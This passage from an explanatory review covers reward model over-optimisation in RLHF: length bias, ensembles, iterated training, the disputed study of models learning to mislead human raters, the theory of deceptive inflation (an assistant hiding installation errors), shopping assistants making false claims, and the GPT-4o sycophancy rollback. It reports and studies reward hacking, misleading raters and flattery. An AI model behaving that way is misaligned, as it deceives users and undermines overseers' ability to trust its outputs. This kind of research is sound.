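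The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-n curve, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. But distances are not comparable between the methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

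### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model can explain why true reward rises more slowly than the proxy's score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then be 1 point better on average, because half of its advantage is noise. An answer that scores 4 points above average will be 2 points better on average, so true reward keeps rising with the score, but half as fast.

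Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to always reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data. Extra length no longer helps at that point, but the reward model keeps rewarding it because no training example corrected the mistake.

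### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. In the example above, halving b to 0.125 would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there.

More comparisons also raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

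Changing the size of the language model had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues later also found that larger models gained less. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both sizes, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy more.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

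DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. In practical RLHF runs, too, the training reward often climbs while scores on other tests peak and decline, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*.

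The gold model makes over-optimisation measurable, but the experiments only measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. They do not cover cases where the labels themselves are a poor guide, for instance because human raters reward flattery or miss a convincing error.

### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. The gain in true reward can be no larger than:

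σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the limit. When K is the smaller term, the model has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds the other term, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, and with an imperfect reward model it risks making answers worse.

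The data term grows with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful KL distance by only about 2.3, so developers with more data can optimise only slightly harder.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. The pattern persisted when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

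For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact curve is uncertain. Growth in direct proportion to M, or to the square root of M, fitted far worse. The researchers used best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. They have yet to test the formula with human preferences or by training a language model.

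### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined what models change to earn a higher reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with preferences taken from users' votes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one from a prompt designed to make it less helpful.

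PPO made answers longer on all three datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range, so any remaining gain could not come from longer answers.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length. If L is 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content. The table compares the results. Win rates are against the SFT model, with language models as judges.

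| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The share was smaller on Stack, partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length. On all three datasets, the length formula gave about the same win rate as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

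Any preference the judges have for long answers explains at most part of the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers was much less effective on WebGPT and RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Training for length must therefore have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

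The reward models learned to favour length even though the evidence for it in the preference data was fairly weak. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Most comparisons were hard for the reward models to learn from, and in the easy ones the longer answer tended to have won.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias and prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models preferred a correct maths solution to an incorrect one when one of the two was deliberately wordy. DeBERTa, an older type of model, preferred the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. For a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute, the figures were 56% and 81%. Correcting for length raised the 56% to 76% and left the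 81% almost unchanged.

### Length control can shift the problem

Early attempts to control length had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues found that penalising long answers often stopped the reward from improving. Balancing the preference data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked well on Stack, where answers averaged only 148 tokens and judges preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. But on RLCD, the balanced version won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, and on WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance.

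*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports much better results from a newer method in its own tests. Standard GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward rescaled to discourage needless length, the model's score on that benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training.

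A model with a good chat score and a stable answer length may still have got worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted points from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, the average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy and confidence did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

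Lamparth and colleagues think that a length penalty discourages caveats because they make answers longer, and that reward models tend to score the resulting confidence highly. The model therefore moved from one feature that the reward model overvalued, length, to another, confidence. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the loss. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of penalty, so other forms of length control may not have this effect.

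The researchers also point out that developers typically test such corrections on a fixed set of answers, whereas training moves the model towards answers that may not resemble that set. They prove that a correction that works and one that merely replaces one bias with another can score identically on a fixed set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The remedy is to optimise against the corrected reward model and measure several features of the new answers, including confidence and accuracy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

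### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, such as by averaging them or using the lowest. An answer that exploits one model's mistake should then score lower, unless the other models share that mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the preference labels were noisy. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when only their fine-tuning differed. Even then, some failures remained because every member made the same mistake.

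Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns to judge the kinds of answers it now receives. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that splitting training over the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise true reward by b · d · log k. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

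In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and optimised against it. After one round, moving the language model far enough from the SFT model drove its gold-model reward below zero. When they restarted each round from the SFT model, the reward after four rounds stayed positive at similar distances. For most methods, improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

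The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Some of the advantage came from having more data, four times as much by the last round. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than a single round, which suggests that fresh comparisons help in themselves. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or combining their scores in an ensemble, did not clearly beat using the latest one. With larger reward models, ensembles came close to the results from pooling all the data.

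Restarting from the SFT model in each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round's model. Once a model had over-optimised, a better reward model often could not repair it, partly because its answers had become too uniform for further training to change them much. Restarting avoids this but discards the earlier training. Apart from the gold model, the models Wolf and colleagues used had well under a billion parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current assistants.

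RLVR avoids much of the problem because it needs no learned reward model. In the ByteDance experiments, scores on tasks with automatic checks rose throughout training. On tasks where a reward model compared answers with a known solution, scores rose until about step 2,800. On tasks such as creative writing, where the reward model could compare answers only with another model's, scores began to fall after about step 2,100.

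## Do models learn to mislead raters? An experiment and its failed replication

The over-optimisation experiments usually used a second reward model in place of people, so they could not show whether answers that exploit a reward model also fool human raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; ICLR 2025). After RLHF, raters accepted many more of the models' wrong answers, although the models were right about as often as before. Another team then found that the training setup had withheld much of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, which changes what the result means.

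### True, human and training rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether careful experts with no time limit would judge an answer correct. The human reward is whether a rater with only a few minutes thinks it is correct. The training reward is the automatic score that RLHF optimises, usually produced by a reward model.

A model may exploit a quirk of the training reward that people don't share, for example by writing gibberish that happens to score well. Developers will notice this when they read the answers, but a weakness that the reward model learned from people is harder to notice. If raters trust confident arguments, the reward model will favour such arguments, and a language model trained against it may become better at convincing people too. Wen and colleagues call this "U-sophistry", with the U for "unintended", whereas in earlier experiments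 researchers had prompted models to deceive people or deliberately trained them to misbehave.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare what raters believed with what was true. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34.

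For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. These raters could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide, too little time for most people to read it all. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. No rater knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

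Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay also depended on the confidence they stated. A judgement made at 100% confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one made at 75% paid $4 or $2. This rewarded overconfidence, since a rater with a 60% chance of being right would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability, but the scheme still gave raters a reason to look for the right answer.

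The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reading task with two reward models. The "task-specific" one learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' judgements (0.59) almost as well as the raters' judgements correlated with one another (0.63). The programs' true correctness correlated less well with raters' judgements (0.49).

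### More approval without more correct answers

The table shows how raters' judgements changed after RLHF. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
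| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters were less accurate than random guessing.

Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540 before RLHF), so less careful work does not explain the rise in their error rate. The rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people do not explain it either.

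The researchers also trained models on the true reward, based on correct answers for the reading task and the full set of tests for programming. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. So reinforcement learning alone did not make wrong answers more convincing. The comparison is weaker for the reading task because the true reward did not depend on the model's argument, and the arguments were often unconvincing, which left raters unsure.

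### What the convincing wrong answers looked like

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through an argument. After training, it argued consistently for one answer, supported it with plausible statistics or selected quotations, and made reasoning errors that were harder to spot.

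After RLHF, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. Raters therefore relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the rater could easily find its error.

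Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe trained on the model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing. The model may not have represented its own programs as wrong, which would have left the probe with no internal sign of an error to detect.

### The missing story

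Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment but came to doubt it, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained models answered about 98% of questions with a single letter, either A or B. The original team's published model from before RLHF already chose B 88.5% of the time.

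Chandna and colleagues found two likely causes in the code. First, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the language model. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86% to 88% of questions as impossible to answer from the shortened version. The language model could do little but guess on those questions.

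Second, both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the story. They therefore could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, or a right answer from a wrong one that sounded equally plausible. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though the code gave the language model part of it, so readers could not have deduced the problem from the list.

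The task-specific training data came from earlier debate experiments, whose judges had not seen the whole story either. But those judges had help that the reward model lacked, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

### What changed with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the general reward model. Llama 2 could not process texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

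That is strong evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy on this task when the necessary information is available. But 49% is no better than guessing between two options, and Chandna and colleagues say they put limited effort into supervised fine-tuning. A model with more thorough fine-tuning might have gained less from RLHF.

The replicators had changed several things at once, so they ran one more version with the new model and prompts but the old restrictions on access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the training reward rose, even without the full text, so either the new model or the new prompts must have stopped the fall. They ran no further test to tell which.

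This result conflicts with the re-examination's own summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. A fairer reading is that the missing text kept the model from learning to answer correctly, but that the fall in accuracy also depended on the model or the prompts.

Chandna and colleagues also used a narrow definition of reward hacking, counting it only if accuracy fell while the training reward rose. Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that answers become more convincing without becoming more accurate, which could happen even if accuracy stayed flat. Only human raters could show whether answers became more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The 28% of answers still wrong in the corrected version could also have become more persuasive.

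They did not rerun the task-specific version with the full text, although its reward model lacked the story too. They also did not run a corrected version of the programming experiment. That experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. However, in the version of the re-examination posted in December 2025, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

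The programming result is therefore harder to dismiss, but it is also the least like ordinary RLHF. Its reward came from two tests so easy that a wrong program could earn full marks, not from a model of human preferences, so the training was closer to RLVR.

### Was the flaw part of the design?

The December 2025 version included a reply from the original team. They said the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because the experiment was a "model organism", a system that researchers build to study a failure under controlled conditions. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, and had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also argued that common training software shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power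 to avoid this.

This defence is partly reasonable, because people often judge answers without reading the sources, and a reward model trained on their judgements will inherit that weakness. But the human raters in this experiment had the story and could look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could never do. The defence also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the language model, since a developer who wants correct answers would try to supply the text those answers depend on.

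The reply also narrows the original claim. The paper says that the behaviour emerged from a standard RLHF pipeline, and contrasts this with an earlier study that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". If the missing information was part of the design, the experiment shows that the behaviour can emerge when the reward is assigned without the information needed to check answers, but not that it emerges by default. The human results still matter, because people with access to the story accepted more wrong answers after the training.

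### Why missing information rewards appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem. They assume that raters see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and prefer whichever outcome seems better under that belief. The reward that RLHF learns is then:

learned reward = sum of (rater's belief in each possible situation × its true value)

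One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points and a failed one −5. If the installation fails and the rater sees the error, the learned reward is −5. If the assistant hides the error, the rater sees a clean log and might think there is an 80% chance the installation worked. The learned reward is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. Hiding the error raises the reward by 12 points, even though the software is just as broken. A successful installation with the same clean log also earns 7, so the reward does not favor it over a hidden failure.

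Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". They also describe "overjustification", where the assistant gives up some real value to make a better impression, such as by filling the screen with detailed logs that the user doesn't want. They prove that when what raters see is fully determined by what happened, any RLHF-trained behaviour that is worse than the best available must involve at least one of these problems.

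The proof assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so collecting more of the same kind would not help. Developers can sometimes work out the true values if they know what raters can see and what raters believe about the rest, but in other cases the comparisons do not contain enough information.

This theory assumes that the model being trained has full information, which the language model in the reading experiment did not have. The theory therefore explains why a reward model without the story would favour plausible arguments, but not how much of the result came from the language model's own lack of information.

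### Changing what the judge knows

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested missing information as a cause more directly by training small Llama models as shop assistants. The assistant had a table of product features, while the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the training feedback.

In one version, the simulated customer rated the assistant before learning whether the product met its needs. Satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of its choices fell below zero. In the other version, the customer learned this before rating, and both satisfaction and real value rose.

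The researchers then tested two of the trained assistants on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Buyers could then keep or return the item. Real value ranged from −1 for buying an unsuitable product to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one, and buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
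|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so an ordinary preference test would have missed the difference. The two versions differed in what the judge knew when giving feedback, so the experiment is good evidence that missing information caused the harm. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is in practice, because a model gave the training feedback and the shop was designed so that customers could not check the assistant's claims.

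The assistants might have made false claims because they, like the reading model, lacked information. The same team tested this in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), using models from the shopping project. They varied what the assistant knew about the feature a customer wanted and counted how often it said that the cheapest product had that feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
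|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

False claims rose most when the information was missing, but they also became common when the model had been told that the product lacked the feature. Questions about the model's beliefs suggested that it had mainly become less likely to report the facts, rather than confused about them. Giving the model full information is therefore not enough to prevent false claims if the judge cannot check what it says.

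### How large is the effect in ordinary training?

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead and note that feedback from users has already caused such problems in deployed products. They object that the reading and programming experiments show little about how strong that incentive is when developers train on paid raters' judgements in the usual way.

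The experiments support the conclusion that RLHF can reward convincing errors when the rater or reward model cannot check the answer. Ordinary training includes some answers that are easy to check, such as a short sum, and others that are slow or impossible to check, such as a summary of a long report. To measure how often raters are fooled after such training, researchers would need to run a human study of models trained with complete inputs and vary how much the people giving feedback can check.

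## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: how user approval rewarded agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Most experiments on sycophancy use test prompts and paid raters, but this model was answering the public, and OpenAI had added users' own ratings to the reward used to train it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

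### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, since they sometimes favour agreeable answers. These ratings were therefore one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

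Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the primary reward scores a correction 1 point higher than an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, while two new signals each score the agreeing answer 0.6 points higher. Adding either signal alone leaves the correction ahead by 0.4 points, but adding both puts the agreeing answer ahead by 0.2.

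Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it.

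Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four OpenAI employees who said users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

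OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

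OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

### How users' ratings differ from paid raters' comparisons

Paid raters usually compare several answers to the same prompt and follow written instructions. A thumbs-up is a user's voluntary reaction to a single answer. The user knows better than any rater what they wanted, but may also want reassurance or already believe a mistake that the answer repeats.

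*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a small study of such signals in another chat product. Models that predicted whether a user would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation ranked chatbot versions much as a reward model trained on preferences did, but the developers judged the predictive models unsuitable as a direct reward.

One reason was that users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the reward came to favour flattery. Users also often left clarifying questions unrated and approved the final answer, which favoured long answers over useful questions. Approval rates differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict approval from the activity alone, regardless of the answer. Approval signals can be good enough to compare finished models and still be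 a poor training target. The developers kept them only as an extra score for ranking sampled answers.

Developers can also keep the sources of feedback separate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained one reward model on "Love" reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot, a second on expert raters' comparisons and a third to detect harmful answers. This makes it easier to see when users and raters disagree, but developers still have to decide how much weight to give each.

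Users do not always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people discussed decisions, such as how to invest or share money, with a chatbot. Participants found a version made deliberately more sycophantic slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so its good A/B results do not show that users liked the sycophancy. They may have liked other changes enough to overlook it.

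### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human feedback before the incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

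To test whether the feedback rewarded agreement, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that convincingly agreed with them against answers that corrected them. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections lacked detail. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

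Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, but they were not the ones who held the mistaken belief, so users rating answers to their own questions might do worse. The researchers also made the test deliberately difficult by using another reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

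Ordinary preference data also favour agreement, but less strongly. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices between answers. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the crowdworker chose, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

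Agreeing with a user is often appropriate, so a general preference for agreement is not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated users' valid claims from their invalid ones, and used a language model to score how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

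| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with valid claims, which weakens the simple explanation that raters reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral and personal claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly preferred less agreement. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of having users give the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences to test the effect.

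### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A model can become much more sycophantic than its raters' preferences would suggest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact change in sycophancy between the starting model and the trained model for an idealised version of RLHF.

For a given prompt, let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the answer's reward. Then:

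change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is an average. Both are calculated over the starting model's own answers. Sycophancy therefore rises when the endorsing answers tend to have higher exponentially weighted rewards. Here β is the inverse of the KL penalty's coefficient in the usual RLHF objective, so a larger β means stronger optimisation.

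Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers endorse a false belief, and that these answers all earn 1 more reward point than the others. At β = 1, training multiplies their weight by e, or about 2.72, and their share becomes:

0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54%

At β = 2 the share is 76%, and at β = 5 it is 98%. If only 1% of answers endorse the belief to begin with, the share at β = 1 rises only to 2.7%, so a model that already gives the right answer almost every time is less affected.

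Choosing the best of several answers has a similar effect. If answers that endorse the user's belief always score higher, best-of-4 sampling returns one whenever any of the four attempts endorses it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of endorsing the belief, this happens 76% of the time.

The reward gap comes from raters' choices between answers that endorse what the user said and answers that correct it, and even a weak preference can matter. If raters choose the endorsing answer 55% of the time in every such pair, the gap under the Bradley-Terry model is only 0.2 points. But with a KL coefficient of 0.1, which is β = 10 here, the share of endorsing answers would rise from 30% to 76%. A small margin in preference data therefore doesn't show that the effect on the model will be small, although real training only approximates this formula.

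Weak optimisation increases the share of whichever group has the higher average reward, but strong optimisation can reverse this if the other group includes a few very high scores. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Endorsing answers have the higher average, so under weak optimisation (β = 0.2) their share rises from 30% to 31%. Under strong optimisation (β = 1) it falls to 7%, because the corrections that score 5 are now heavily favoured.

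Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with thumbs ratings, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Data from Chatbot Arena only partly support this. Its users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, but their overall preference for agreement was no stronger than that of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

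### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such reward gaps are by taking questions from Sharma's team's published test set and adding a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

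The gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on prompts where supportive answers scored higher and less common on the rest. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

The 30% to 40% figure is a rough guide. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone or length, which also affect reward model scores. One sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that would hardly be a failure. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models than the three tested.

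### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

If the reward favours endorsing a false belief, developers could subtract points for doing so. Shapira and colleagues propose this corrected reward:

r_corrected = r − λA

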